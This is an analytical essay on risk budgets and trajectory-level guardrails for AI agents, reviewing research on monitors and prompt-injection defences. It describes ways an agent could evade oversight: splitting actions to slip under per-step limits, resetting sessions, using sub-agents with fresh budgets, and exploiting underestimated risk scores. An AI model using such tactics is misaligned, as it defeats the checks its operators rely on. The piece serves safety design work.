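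The union bound leaves some of the risk budget unused when failures overlap, but Ono and colleagues expect little overlap in most practical problems, since a vehicle that hits one obstacle doesn't usually hit another. If failures are independent and the limit is 1%, the unused share is negligible.

A planner can also find good shares without handling each one separately. According to Tech Briefs, Masahiro Ono and Yoshiaki Kuwata, working for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, moved the joint limit into the planner's cost function, which in effect adds a penalty for risk. The planner takes a risk wherever the benefit exceeds the penalty, so a higher penalty makes it take less risk in total.

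Recent methods re-divide the risk repeatedly during the journey. Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, describe a controller that plans ten steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again from the vehicle's new position. Each time, it chooses both the shares of risk and one of 125 predefined feedback laws, which determine how strongly the vehicle corrects its course. In their test, a simulated vehicle had to reach a target while keeping the joint risk of leaving a region or hitting an obstacle to at most 15%. Trying every feedback law took 224 seconds per decision on average. The fastest of their three methods took 0.35 seconds, which makes it much more plausible to re-divide the risk while a system is running.

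However, the 15% limit applies only to the ten steps of the current plan, and each new plan starts with a full 15%. All of a plan's risk may fall on the first step, which is the only one the vehicle carries out. So the limit alone would permit a risk of up to 80% over ten steps travelled (1 − 0.85^10). The actual risk was presumably far lower, but the method doesn't bound the risk of the whole trip.

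### A budget for an agent that adapts

A route planner divides the risk among steps that are known in advance, but the billing agent's steps aren't known until it runs. Its action 5,000 depends on what it found at action 4,999, so nobody can assign a share of the risk to each of the 10,000 actions before the run starts.

The guardrail can start with a balance of ε and check each proposed action against it. If the action's hazard is no larger than the balance, the guardrail allows the action and subtracts the hazard from the balance. Otherwise it blocks the action, and the agent takes a safe alternative with a hazard of zero. Under this rule the cumulative risk can't exceed ε, however the agent chooses its actions.

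The proof works backwards from the end of the run. With no actions left, the remaining risk is zero, which is certainly no more than the balance. Now suppose the claim holds whenever n actions remain, and consider an agent with n + 1 actions left and a balance of b. Its next action has a hazard of h, which is at most b. Harm occurs immediately with probability h. If it doesn't, n actions remain with a balance of b − h, and by assumption the risk from there on is at most b − h. Therefore:

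risk from here on ≤ h + (1 − h) × (b − h) ≤ h + (b − h) = b

So the claim also holds with n + 1 actions left and, by induction, for a run of any length. At the start of the run the balance is ε. The claim holds even if the agent reacts to every result and plans around the balance, because the bound on the remaining n actions holds after every possible outcome of the current one.

This limit on cumulative risk does not depend on T. It stays at ε for ten actions or ten million, whereas the limit under the veto rule approaches 1 as the run gets longer. The bound is nearly exact. An agent that uses up a 1% budget in many small, equal steps has a cumulative risk of about 0.995%.

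The hazard has to account for everything that influenced the agent's choice. Suppose the agent, but not the guardrail, has read a note saying that the database is live. The guardrail may correctly estimate that a type of command is harmless 99.99% of the time, but that estimate doesn't apply when the agent chose the command because of the note.

The budget can also be used with the plausible-set estimates that Bengio and colleagues proposed. With probability at least 1 − δ, none of those estimates is ever below the true hazard, and as long as that holds, the true hazards of the allowed actions sum to at most ε. The chance of harm over the whole run is therefore at most δ + ε. An operator who wants to limit that chance to 1% could set δ and ε to 0.5% each. But pessimistic estimates use up the budget quickly. In the earlier example, under one far-fetched theory, a harmless command had a one-in-100,000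 chance of destroying records. At that rate, 1,000 uses of the command would use up 1%.

### Ten thousand actions on a budget of 1%

If the billing agent's 10,000 actions share a 1% budget equally, each may have a hazard of at most 0.000001, almost the same as the strict threshold calculated earlier.

Most of its actions need far less than that, though. Suppose 9,990 of them, mostly reading files and running tests, have a hazard of only 0.00000001 each. Together they use about 0.0001, or a hundredth of the budget. The other ten actions can then have a hazard of about 0.00099 each, nearly a thousand times the equal share. The original guardrail, with its threshold of 0.001, would also have allowed those ten, but it set no limit on the number of such actions.

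The budget also works for the earlier mixture of actions where the fixed threshold failed: 80 irreversible actions with a hazard of one in ten thousand each, and 9,920 routine ones with a hazard of one in ten million each. The hazards add up to about 0.9%, so a 1% budget covers the whole job. If the company accepts only 0.5%, it can set aside 0.1% for the routine actions and use the remaining 0.4% for 40 of the irreversible ones.

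This works only if the guardrail can tell very small hazards apart. If its lowest possible estimate is one in a million, the 9,990 routine actions use up 0.00999 and leave only 0.00001 for the ten that matter, so the budget is no better than equal shares. One remedy is to deduct nothing for actions that cannot do damage, such as reading files in a sandbox without credentials. The sandbox might still have a hole, so it would make sense to deduct that risk once for all the actions that rely on the sandbox.

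The same goes for the database that might be live. A guardrail that doesn't receive the results of actions would count a risk of 0.001 for every command and reach a 1% total after ten commands. If the guardrail does receive results, and they show that the first command did no harm, it can count the 0.001 once and treat the remaining commands as adding no risk.

### Runs of unknown length

The balance rule works even if nobody knows how long the run will be, but it doesn't reserve any risk for later actions, so an agent could use up the whole risk budget in the first hour. Operators may therefore want to release the budget gradually. If the run has no fixed end, the shares have to form a series with a finite sum.

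A simple choice gives action t a share of ε/(t(t + 1)). The first action gets half the budget, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. Each share equals ε/t − ε/(t + 1), so the intermediate terms cancel and the total never exceeds ε. The early shares are too generous for most purposes, however, and the later ones soon become tiny. An alternative is to release the budget in blocks, with half of it spread over the first 1,000 actions, a quarter over the next 2,000, an eighth over the next 4,000 and so on. For a budget of 1%:

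| Schedule | Share of action 1 | Share of action 100 | Share of action 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares over 10,000 actions | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| ε/(t(t + 1)) | 0.005 | 0.00000099 | 0.0000000001 |
| Blocks that double in length | 0.000005 | 0.000005 | 0.00000008 |

If a schedule's shares never increase, action t can receive at most ε/t, because each of the first t shares is at least as large as action t's share and their sum cannot exceed ε. With ε = 0.01, action 10,000 can therefore receive at most one in a million, and only if nothing is left for later actions. Carrying unused shares forward loosens this limit considerably. The proof restricts only the total, so an agent that spent its first 9,999 actions reading files could use nearly everything the schedule had released by then.

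An agent that runs forever can stay within a fixed total risk only if its hazard per action shrinks towards zero. If even the safest useful action has a hazard of one in ten million, the agent can take at most 100,000 actions within a 1% total. Cursor's system would need an average hazard of at most one in a billion to keep the total for its 10 million tool calls within 1%. An operator who finds this unreasonable has to either accept a higher total or admit that the company can recover from the harm, and count expected harms instead.

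### When the budget runs out

The order in which the agent uses its risk budget matters. In the earlier example of a job with 80 irreversible actions, suppose the budget is 0.5% and the irreversible actions are evenly spaced, one in every 125 actions. If the guardrail allows any action that the remaining budget covers, the first 44 irreversible actions go through. It blocks the forty-fifth, at action 5,625, and every later one. Routine actions continue until about action 6,050, when the remaining budget no longer covers even reading a file. The agent then stops, having done just over half of the irreversible work. Reserving 0.1% for routine actions at the start would have let it run to the end, but with four fewer irreversible actions.

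Stopping can also be dangerous. If the balance runs out halfway through a database migration, the records may be in a worse state than if the migration had never started or had finished. The proof assumes that the alternative to a blocked action is harmless, which is false in cases like this. A sensible guardrail would check, before the agent starts such an operation, that the balance covers the risk of either finishing or undoing it. If waiting is also risky, as with the ageing disk that might fail, the guardrail has to deduct that risk from the balance too.

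A large unused budget creates the opposite problem. If the billing agent reaches its last action having used only 0.1%, the rule lets that action have a hazard of 0.9%, nine times the original threshold. The total is still within 1%, but almost all of it now depends on a single estimate. An operator who doesn't fully trust the estimates could also keep a per-action threshold and require each action to pass both checks.

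A person can always add to an exhausted risk budget, and most companies probably would. But each addition raises the total risk accepted. Someone who starts with a 1% budget and approves another 1% every time the agent asks has accepted a total of about 10% by the tenth budget.

### Fresh budgets for new runs and copies

Automatic resets let risk compound across days, just as per-action limits let it compound across actions. If the company gives the agent a new risk budget of 1% every morning, the permitted risk of having lost the records reaches 63% after 100 days. An agent could also get around its limit by ending a session early and resuming the work in a new one, or by handing parts of the job to sub-agents with their own budgets.

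Whether a reset is legitimate depends on who bears the harm. If 1,000 companies each run one billing agent with a 1% risk budget, up to ten of them will lose their records on average. Each company may accept its own 1% risk, but the developer that supplies all 1,000 agents may not accept the total. If the agents all work for the same company on the same database, they need a common budget. It seems best to attach the budget to whatever is at risk, here the records, so that every agent and session that touches them shares it.

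Agents that share a risk budget need a way to divide it. *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tatonnement* extends the engineers' method to this case with a market. Tâtonnement is an economist's term for adjusting a price until demand matches supply, and here the good for sale is risk. An agent that can make good use of risk buys more of it, while the probability that the group violates its constraints stays below the level the user chose. This would require software agents to bid honestly, which nobody should assume if the guardrail is meant to protect against those same agents.

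### LawZero's two thresholds

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues at LawZero set two separate limits. A per-release threshold caps how much releasing one of the predictor's answers may raise the odds of harm compared with withholding it. A second limit caps the increase from the entire deployment, compared with a system that withholds every answer.

Both limits are in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. Adding 0.01 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.01, whatever they were before.

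Bengio and colleagues state that the per-release threshold does not imply the trajectory limit. Many releases that are each acceptable could combine into a large effect, so the developers of a real system have to check the trajectory limit separately or assume that it holds. To derive it from the per-release threshold, they would have to establish a rule for how changes at single releases add up over the deployment. If the deployment has bounded length, that rule would let them divide the total among releases, with a fixed threshold or an online budget. Bengio and colleagues leave resets, online accumulation and thresholds that change over time to future work.

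Suppose, for illustration, that the increases add up. Each release raises the log-odds by 0.01, which few people would object to, and the risk without any releases is one in a million. After 1,000 releases, the log-odds have risen by 10 and the odds have grown by a factor of about 22,000, so the risk is about 2%. After 2,000 releases, it is 99.8%. This is worse than compounding equal hazards, because each release multiplies the risk already built up.

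The increases don't always add up to the total risk, and they can hide it. Suppose two answers would each reveal the password to the customer database, and the guardrail evaluates each one as if the other will be released. Withholding only one would change nothing, because the other would still reveal the password. Each release therefore adds nothing to the log-odds of harm, yet releasing both is far more dangerous than releasing neither. Summing hazards avoids this problem because it counts each harm only at the action where it first occurs.

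The trajectory limit also differs from ε because it is relative to the background risk. A limit of 0.7 lets the odds roughly double, so a background risk of one in a million could rise to about two in a million, and a background risk of 10% could rise to about 18%. A relative limit is reasonable if the aim is to hold the system responsible only for the harm it adds. A company that wants no more than a 1% chance of losing its records would still need an estimate of the background risk to convert that 1% into a trajectory limit.

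Most of the paper's safety argument concerns a different danger, that training produces a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way. One of its examples is a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users over 100 critical turns each. If a randomly chosen predictor had an independent 1% chance of making each of the 10,000 necessary errors, the chance of making all of them would be 10^(−20000). Bengio and colleagues offer this only to give a sense of scale. Even if such predictors are that rare, the argument doesn't help against accumulation, which requires no errors. Each turn could be almost harmless, and correctly judged so, while the whole conversation does damage.

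### A shared budget for language-model agents

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, built a guardrail for language-model agents. It gives each task a single budget of 20 points and deducts points for each step according to how risky the step looks. A set of rules first assigns the step 0.5, 2, 6 or 12 points, depending on its risk level. The rules then reduce this number by a fifth for read-only steps, multiply it by 2.2 for irreversible steps, and multiply it by 1.8 for steps that send something outside the organisation. A language model also rates the step, and the guardrail combines the two scores.

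Before each step, the system samples 200 possible outputs and scores them. It then averages roughly the worst twentieth of the scores, giving the most weight to the very worst, and compares the result with the remaining points. If the average is within the remaining points, the agent proceeds and the guardrail deducts points for what actually happened. Otherwise, the agent must propose another step. After a set number of failed attempts, such as three, the guardrail returns a safe standard response and ends the task.

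On Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, the method reduced the success rate of attacks, averaged over four models, from 76.89% to 45.15% for malicious instructions put directly into the prompt and from 48.60% to 29.73% for instructions hidden in material the agent reads. Performance on tasks without an attack rose slightly, from 61.81% to 63.63%. On AgentDojo, the success rate of attacks fell from 47.51% to 3.93% for GPT-4o and from 6.78% to 1.36% for the newer GPT-5.2. The method took 2.34 times as much computation as running the agent without a defence.

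When Pan and colleagues removed the budget, the average success rate of the direct attacks rose to 85.5%, higher than with no defence. This doesn't show that a shared budget works better than a limit on each step, because without the budget the guardrail seems to have had no grounds for blocking anything. A fair test would use the same scores with a fixed threshold for every step, but their experiments don't include one.

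The guarantee from the proof above doesn't carry over either. The points are not probabilities, so a budget of 20 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of disaster. Also, 200 samples are too few to detect rare events reliably. An outcome with a probability of one in ten thousand would appear in only about 2% of the checks, so "tail risk" here means something closer to the worst case in twenty.

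The design also suits short tasks better than long ones. Under the rules alone, a low-risk step that only reads something uses 0.4 points, so 50 of them use up the 20-point budget. The billing agent would need 4,000 points just to read 10,000 files. Pan and colleagues tried budgets from 5 to 10,000 points and found that larger ones allowed more useful work but also more attacks. They chose 20 as a good compromise for their benchmarks. Longer runs would need a larger budget, or the points deducted for routine steps would have to be cut nearly to zero.

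### The budget is only as good as the estimates

An obvious objection is that the guardrail doesn't know the hazards and can only subtract its own estimates. Every error goes straight into the total:

cumulative risk ≤ ε + the expected sum of all underestimates

If every estimate is ten times too low, a budget of 1% permits a risk of 10%. If each estimate is too low by one in a million, 10,000 actions can bring the total risk to 2%, double the limit. And if the guardrail mistakes the only copy of the customer table for a leftover, it deducts almost nothing for an action that may destroy all the customer data, while nearly the whole budget remains.

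A per-action threshold has the same weakness, since a tenfold underestimate turns a threshold of 0.001 into one of 0.01. But with a threshold, the guardrail only has to judge whether each action's risk is above or below one value. With a budget, it has to estimate the size of every hazard, including the tiny ones, because thousands of them add up. This seems to be the strongest objection to budgets. Sorting actions into a few broad classes and assigning each class a deliberately high risk would help, though it brings back some of the waste of equal shares.

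Random errors do less damage because some of them cancel out. Pan and colleagues altered 10% of their guardrail's scores at random, and the success rate of direct attacks rose only from 45.15% to 45.61%, while performance without an attack fell from 63.63% to 59.37%. They didn't test errors that all go in the same direction, which are likely in practice because one scoring model makes all the estimates and the guardrail lets through the actions whose hazards it has underestimated. An agent under pressure to finish would also learn which risky actions get low risk estimates.

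A budget at least makes a systematic error easier to notice. The hazard estimates that the guardrail counts against the budget during a run add up to a forecast of how often such runs end in harm. If 100 runs each use up 1%, the company should expect about one loss, and five losses would be strong evidence that the estimates are too low. For a harm that must not happen even once, the company would have to look for that evidence in near misses or simulated runs.

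## Judging the whole course of action

A risk budget adds up the hazards of single actions, so it still needs a sound estimate for each one. If the guardrail assesses each action separately, it can estimate near-zero risk for every step of a plan that will very probably end in disaster, because the danger comes from how the steps combine. Another view is that the guardrail should therefore judge the whole plan, or at least the trajectory so far.

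### Two dangerous plans

Suppose the billing agent is short of disk space. It deletes the local backup of the customer records, then the off-site backup, then the standby copy of the database. Finally it runs a cleanup script with a bug that has an 80% chance of wiping the live table. Permanent loss requires all four steps, because the company could restore the table from any surviving copy, and the live table would stay intact if the script never ran.

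One way to measure the risk a step adds is to take the risk if the agent stops right after it and subtract the risk if the agent stops right before it. If nothing else threatens the live table, the three deletions add no risk and the script adds 0.8. A guardrail will block the script at any sensible threshold if its risk estimate accounts for the loss of all the copies. If the estimate leaves out the history, it will be based on the normal case, in which backups exist, and the guardrail will let the script run.

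Suppose the agent deletes 100 old archive files without opening them. There is an 80% chance that one of the files holds the only copy of some customer records. Each file is equally likely to be that one, and nobody would notice the loss for months. Each deletion adds 0.8 percentage points of risk, so all 100 are allowed under a 1% threshold, even though the total risk of losing the records is 80%. Knowing about the earlier deletions doesn't help, because the next one still adds only 0.8 points.

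The delay in noticing a loss matters because, without it, the hazard would rise with each harmless deletion and pass 1% at the 27th. The guardrail would then stop the agent, but only after the agent had run a cumulative risk of 20.8%.

### The added risks sum to the total

Let V_t be the probability of harm, given everything known after t actions, if the agent abstains from then on. V_0 is the risk if the agent never starts. The added risk of action t is then:

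added risk of action t = (risk if the agent takes action t and then abstains) − V_(t−1)

The first term is the average of V_t over the possible results of the action, so the added risk is the expected change from V_(t−1) to V_t. When we add these changes up over all T actions, the intermediate values cancel:

expected sum of added risks = expected V_T − V_0 = risk of the whole plan − risk of never starting

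The sum is an expected value because later actions depend on what the agent finds. Suppose the agent runs a check and, half the time, goes on to run a command that adds 2% risk. The plan's expected added risk is then half of 2%, or 1%.

Measuring this way also avoids the double counting that occurs if every estimate covers all harm until the end of the run. When the billing agent deletes its old backup, it adds the risk that the ageing disk fails with no backup to restore from. The later migration adds only the risk of going wrong itself.

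If each action adds at most c to the risk, a plan of T actions adds at most Tc, including the risk of delayed harm. But a dangerous plan can still pass if its risk is spread over enough actions. A plan that adds a total risk D in n equal parts passes at every step once n is at least D/c. An 80% risk needs 80 steps at a threshold of 1%, or 800 at the billing agent's threshold of 0.001, where 1,000 steps are enough for certain disaster. The plan with the cleanup script can't pass this way, because all its risk arrives with one command. Many of the failures people fear from coding agents, such as a dropped table, are similarly concentrated, so a threshold that takes earlier actions into account would still stop many of them.

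### Compared with what?

These results depend on measuring each step against stopping now. Other comparisons give different verdicts on the same two plans at a threshold of 1%:

| What the guardrail measures | Cleanup script plan | Archive plan |
|---|---|---|
| The step by itself, ignoring the history | 0 at every step; blocks nothing | 0.8% at every step; blocks nothing |
| Stopping after the step, compared with stopping now | 0, 0, 0, 80%; blocks the script | 0.8% at every step; blocks nothing |
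| Stopping after the step, compared with never having started | 0, 0, 0, 80%; blocks the script | 0.8%, 1.6%, 2.4% and so on; blocks the second deletion |
| Finishing the plan, compared with stopping now | 80% at every step; blocks the first deletion | 80% at the first step; blocks the first deletion |

If the guardrail's forecast has the agent carrying out the rest of the plan, the guardrail blocks both plans at the start. That seems right for the archive files but is stricter than necessary for the backups, since the guardrail could let the agent delete one redundant copy and block the script later. If the forecast includes the guardrail's later vetoes, the three deletions pass again.

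Measuring against stopping now can also be too strict, because some operations are dangerous only if they are interrupted. Suppose the risk of losing the records is zero before a migration, 5% halfway through and zero again at the end. A 1% threshold on added risk blocks the start, which adds five points, even though the migration as a whole adds none. A guardrail that evaluated the migration as a single plan would allow it.

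The comparison with never having started works like a risk budget because it keeps a running total. Its weakness is that an agent can offset new risk with earlier reductions. If the agent makes a backup that lowers the risk by five points, it can then add five points of new risk and leave the company no safer than before.

Researchers faced the same choice when they tried to penalise AI agents for side effects. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested several baselines for measuring side effects in small grid worlds. When the penalty applied to any irreversible departure from the starting state, the agent took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. When the penalty compared the result with what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent rescued a vase from a belt, earned its reward,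 and then put the vase back to be smashed. Comparing each action with inaction at that step removed both incentives.

But that comparison misses delayed effects if it covers only the next moment. When the agent puts a vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulated what would follow if the agent did nothing after either choice. V_t in the derivation above also captures delayed effects, because it covers all later harm.

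Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, turned the stop-now comparison into a veto rule for agents that learn by trial and error. They estimate the chance of disaster if the agent takes its action before a backup policy takes over, then subtract the chance if the backup takes over immediately. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the backup takes control. In simulated robotics tasks, this led to far fewer unsafe runs during training than standard methods. The rule also works in situations that are already dangerous, such as the ageing disk, because the least bad option adds little risk compared with doing nothing and is therefore allowed.

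### What counts as one action

The archive plan passes only because the agent deletes the files one at a time. If the agent ran a script that deleted all 100 files in one tool call, the added risk would be 80% and the guardrail would block the call, even though the harm would be the same. An agent that learns from being blocked would also have a reason to split its work into small steps.

A per-action limit therefore needs a principled unit, and the obvious candidates all have problems. Tool calls are easy to count, but their size depends on how someone designed the tools. Counting only actions that change something outside the agent leaves out the reading and testing, but still treats the 100 deletions as 100 separate actions. If a new unit started at every point where the guardrail can intervene, a guardrail that checked twice as often would, absurdly, permit twice as much risk.

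Grouping steps by purpose looks more promising, but someone would have to decide which level of purpose counts. "Clear out the archive" is naturally one act, but every step of the billing agent's work also serves the purpose of reworking the billing system, so by that standard all 10,000 actions are one act. The agent's own description of its work is a poor guide if the guardrail exists because nobody fully trusts the agent.

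Measuring the total added risk doesn't require choosing a unit of action, because the total is the same however the plan is divided. LawZero's separate limit on a whole deployment has this advantage over its limit on each release. But a limit on the total still needs a defined start and end, so new sessions and copies of the agent remain a problem.

### Checking each action against the history

Several guardrails published in 2026 use the history, a forecast or both. They produce scores that are supposed to rise when a run is likely to end in harm, but none of them calculates the probabilities defined above.

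*SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang et al., 2026) adds a history check to SafeScientist, an AI research agent whose existing monitor judges each tool call separately. Before each call runs, a language model assesses whether the request is harmful, whether the call forms a dangerous combination with earlier ones, and whether the call is safe by itself. If the model finds a dangerous combination, the system changes the call, even if the call is safe by itself.

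The new check was tested on 80 runs in which the old monitor had approved every call but GPT-4o judged the run as a whole unsafe. It flagged at least one call in 63 of them, or 78.8%. The rate was about 83% in biology and medicine but 64% in information science. In one run that it missed, an agent auditing data access looked up employees in a directory, matched them with their publications and fetched their pay bands. Together these calls produced a sensitive profile of each person. The check gave the run a risk score of zero, probably because its designers had tuned it to dangerous sequences of laboratory work.

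The old monitor's score on these 80 runs is zero by construction, so the result shows that the history helps but overstates the gap between the two systems. The runs were also short, averaging 3.5 tool calls and never exceeding seven. Since all the tasks were high-risk, the experiment doesn't measure how often the check would interrupt harmless work. The check lengthened runs by 37% to 44%.

### Forecasting from the history

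A monitor that forecasts violations can give a warning before the agent takes the dangerous step. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) recorded 357 runs of agents on 40 office and technical tasks. Their monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules turn these into one of five risk levels. Dhodapkar and Pishori used 285 of the runs to estimate how often agents move from each level to the next in each category of task. The monitor uses those frequencies to calculate the chance of a violation within the next few steps.

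On the other 72 runs, the monitor detected 94.7% of violations, warned an average of 3.7 steps ahead, and flagged 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step without any history detected 52.6% of violations and flagged 38.2% of safe runs. Giving that model the three most recent actions raised detection only to 57.9% and raised false alarms to 47.1%.

The category of task may explain most of this result, so it may be weaker evidence for forecasting than it looks. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 technical runs. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task before the agent did anything would catch 96.8% of the violations in the full set and flag 11.7% of the safe runs.

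The labels are also crude. The rules count it as a violation if an agent reads sensitive data and then makes an irreversible network request, regardless of what it sends. An agent that removed every private detail before emailing a summary could still count as having leaked data.

*DreamGuard* was trained on the same collection of runs. It compresses the trajectory into a fixed-size internal state, predicts the state after the proposed action, and uses that prediction to score immediate and future hazards separately. On held-out runs from that collection, it detected 96.3% of the unsafe runs and flagged 3.7% of the safe ones. GuardAgent, which mainly checks the current action, detected 88.9% of the unsafe runs but flagged 66.7% of the safe ones. On three other benchmarks, DreamGuard detected between 74% and 77% of unsafe runs and flagged between 10% and 29% of safe ones.

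One worked example shows how much the labels matter. An agent has to update a vulnerable software package. It reads an internal vulnerability report, searches the code and then sends a request to the public Python package index. The benchmark labels that request hazardous, although it is an ordinary part of the job. DreamGuard's risk score fell to 0.007 just before the request and jumped to 0.921 when the agent proposed it, so it gave no early warning here either.

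In a live test with 100 cases, DreamGuard kept 35 of 48 unsafe cases safe and preserved 47 of 52 harmless tasks. TS-Guard, a model trained to check tool calls one step at a time, kept 32 unsafe cases safe and preserved the same number of harmless tasks. Without a guardrail, the figures were 9 and 49. DreamGuard's advantage over TS-Guard was three unsafe cases, in runs of at most six steps.

The history seems to help largely by reducing false alarms. Without its memory of the trajectory, DreamGuard detected every unsafe run on one security benchmark but also flagged 73.7% of the safe ones, compared with 9.8% when it had that memory.

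### Judging complete runs

In the broadest comparison, *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested its own guardrail and more than a dozen other models on 4,033 trajectories. It counted an unsafe run as missed if a model hadn't intervened by the last step at which it could still prevent the harm. AgentDoG and ShieldAgent, two models built to judge whole trajectories, missed the fewest unsafe runs but flagged most of the safe ones.

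| Guardrail | What it judges | Unsafe runs missed | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | Whole trajectory | 4.7% | 65.3% |
| AgentDoG | Whole trajectory | 8.2% | 58.7% |
| StepSafe, larger version | Each action, with the history | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with a monitoring prompt | Each action, with the history | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| StepGuard | Each action, with the history | 32.7% | 21.5% |
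| SafePred | Each action, with its predicted consequences | 36.1% | 34.8% |

Detectors that judge whole trajectories can produce few false alarms. In DreamGuard's tests, a newer version of AgentDoG flagged only 0.9% of safe runs on one benchmark, but it also found only 37% of the unsafe ones. A detector's training and threshold can matter more than how much of the run it judges. For example, Claude Sonnet 5, a general-purpose model given a suitable prompt, flagged fewer than half as many safe runs as the specialised StepSafe model and missed about as many unsafe ones.

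### Plans change

One objection to judging plans is that agents often don't have them. Even if the billing agent writes down a plan on the first day, it can depart from that plan on the second, so a guardrail that approves the plan in advance may approve something the agent never does.

The usual reply is to make a new forecast before every action. This removes some of the uncertainty as the run goes on, but current forecasts look only a few steps ahead. DreamGuard's developers trained it to recognise trouble up to three steps ahead. Dhodapkar and Pishori look for states from which a violation within five steps is very likely. Both horizons are too short to link a backup deleted at action 2,000 with a migration at action 7,000.

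But extending the horizon too far can make a reckless agent and a careful one look equally risky. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's model, an agent's exposure to data and tools never decreases and each state leaves some chance of moving up, so the chance of an eventual violation is 100% from every state. They therefore limit the forecast to a few steps and point out that real agents finish their tasks and stop.

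Early evidence is often ambiguous too. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses 1,000 trajectories to test whether a model can predict an unethical outcome from steps that each look acceptable. In one example, a university department publishes its admissions criteria, changes their weights and discusses how well applicants fit with faculty members, all in preparation for favouring particular candidates. An honest department might do the same things, so blocking the department at this point would mean guessing its motives.

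The stop-now comparison avoids part of this difficulty because it requires only a forecast of what will happen if the agent does nothing more, not of what the agent will choose. Its drawback is that it permits the archive plan.

### Evidence buried in a long history

Most of a long history is irrelevant, and the few important facts may be thousands of actions apart. The guardrail can keep a running summary, but it then has to select what to keep before it is clear what will matter. A summary of the billing agent's first 2,000 actions could easily omit one deleted backup.

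*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compresses the whole trajectory at once. One model turns the transcript into 16 vectors meant to capture the evidence of risk. A second model reads the full transcript along with the vectors and classifies the run as safe or unsafe. On ASSEBench, a collection of agent transcripts, this method found 85% to 89% of unsafe runs, depending on the underlying model. MAGE, which updates a running memory, found 70% to 81%.

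Hong and colleagues also tested both methods on texts of increasing length. As the context grew to more than 8,000 words, their method's safety rate fell from about 79% to 76%, while MAGE's fell from about 78% to 55%. But they sorted the paragraphs by relevance, with the most relevant first, so the test shows that their method tolerates a lot of extra text after the evidence, not that it can find evidence buried in the middle. A run of 10,000 actions would also produce far more than 8,000 words.

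A monitor's performance on short runs may be a poor predictor of its performance on long ones. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) describes tests of seven monitors on sessions of up to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted this. An operator would have to test a monitor on sessions as long as the ones it will monitor in use.

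### Detection that comes too late

Judging a run after it ends is useful for an investigation but can't bring back deleted records. The simplest solution is to run the same detector on the unfinished trajectory before each action. The detector in *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) can work while the agent is still acting because it reads a language model's internal states. Each state depends only on the text before it, so the score partway through is the same as if the run had ended there.

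The guardrail then has to intervene at the right time. Gu and colleagues mark three points in every unsafe run: the first step at which the risk is visible, the step that breaks the rules, and the last step at which intervention can still prevent the harm. They train their guardrail to let the agent continue before the first point, ask for clarification once the risk is visible, and stop the agent by the last point. In the cleanup script plan, it might ask a question when the agent proposes to delete the last remaining copy, because a question at that stage causes little disruption and the answer could save the backup. A guardrail that waits for the script would still save the records, but it would leave the company with no backups.

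The larger version of StepSafe first intervened at the last preventable step in 29.3% of 1,260 unsafe runs and missed that step in 10.9%. In the remaining 60% or so, it intervened earlier, which prevents the harm but may also stop some harmless work.

For the archive files, there is no single last step at which the harm can still be prevented. If the guardrail flags the deletions and stops the agent after 50 of them, there is already a 40% chance that the only copy of some records is gone. To keep that risk below 1%, it would have to stop the agent after the first file, when the history contains almost no evidence of a problem.

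## Weighing each risk against its benefit

The limits described so far don't account for the benefit of taking a risk. A veto rule with a threshold of 0.001 blocks both an urgent security fix and a trivial tidy-up if each carries a risk of 0.002. Another view is that a fixed threshold is the wrong kind of rule because a larger benefit should be able to justify a larger risk.

The fullest case against fixed thresholds comes from moral philosophy. Some moral theories forbid certain acts, such as killing an innocent person, however much good would result. Such a prohibition is clear enough when everyone knows the facts, but the theory also needs a rule for acts that only might break it. The obvious rule is to forbid an act when the probability that it breaks the prohibition exceeds some threshold.

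### The two skiers

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, test that answer with the case of a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to stop the skier in time is to shoot. Under the moral theory in question, one should kill a deliberate attacker in defence of others, but killing someone who endangers them innocently is absolutely forbidden. The skier may be oblivious, so the theory needs a threshold for how likely innocence must be before shooting is forbidden.

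Suppose the limit is 5% and the skier has a 4% chance of being innocent. The theory allows the shot. A second skier on another path threatens a different ten people and also has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the first. The theory allows that shot too. But the chance that at least one of the skiers is innocent is

1 − 0.96² = 0.0784

or about 7.8%, which is over the limit. The theory seems to permit each shot and forbid the pair.

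A defender could reply that the threshold applies only to single acts, so shooting both skiers separately is permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* makes this hard to defend with a variation in which the shooter has one bullet and can kill both skiers with it. That single act carries a 7.8% risk, so the theory forbids it, but it is hard to believe that using a second bullet would make the killings permissible.

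Under the principle of agglomeration, if each of two acts is permitted, doing both is also permitted. The principle needs a qualification, which Huemer (2010) illustrates with a bomb in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*. Cutting either the red or the blue wire defuses the bomb, but cutting both sets it off. Huemer therefore applies the principle only if each act is permitted whether or not the agent performs the other. The skier case meets this condition because neither shot affects the other skier's guilt or the danger to the other group.

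### Three ways to treat a possible violation

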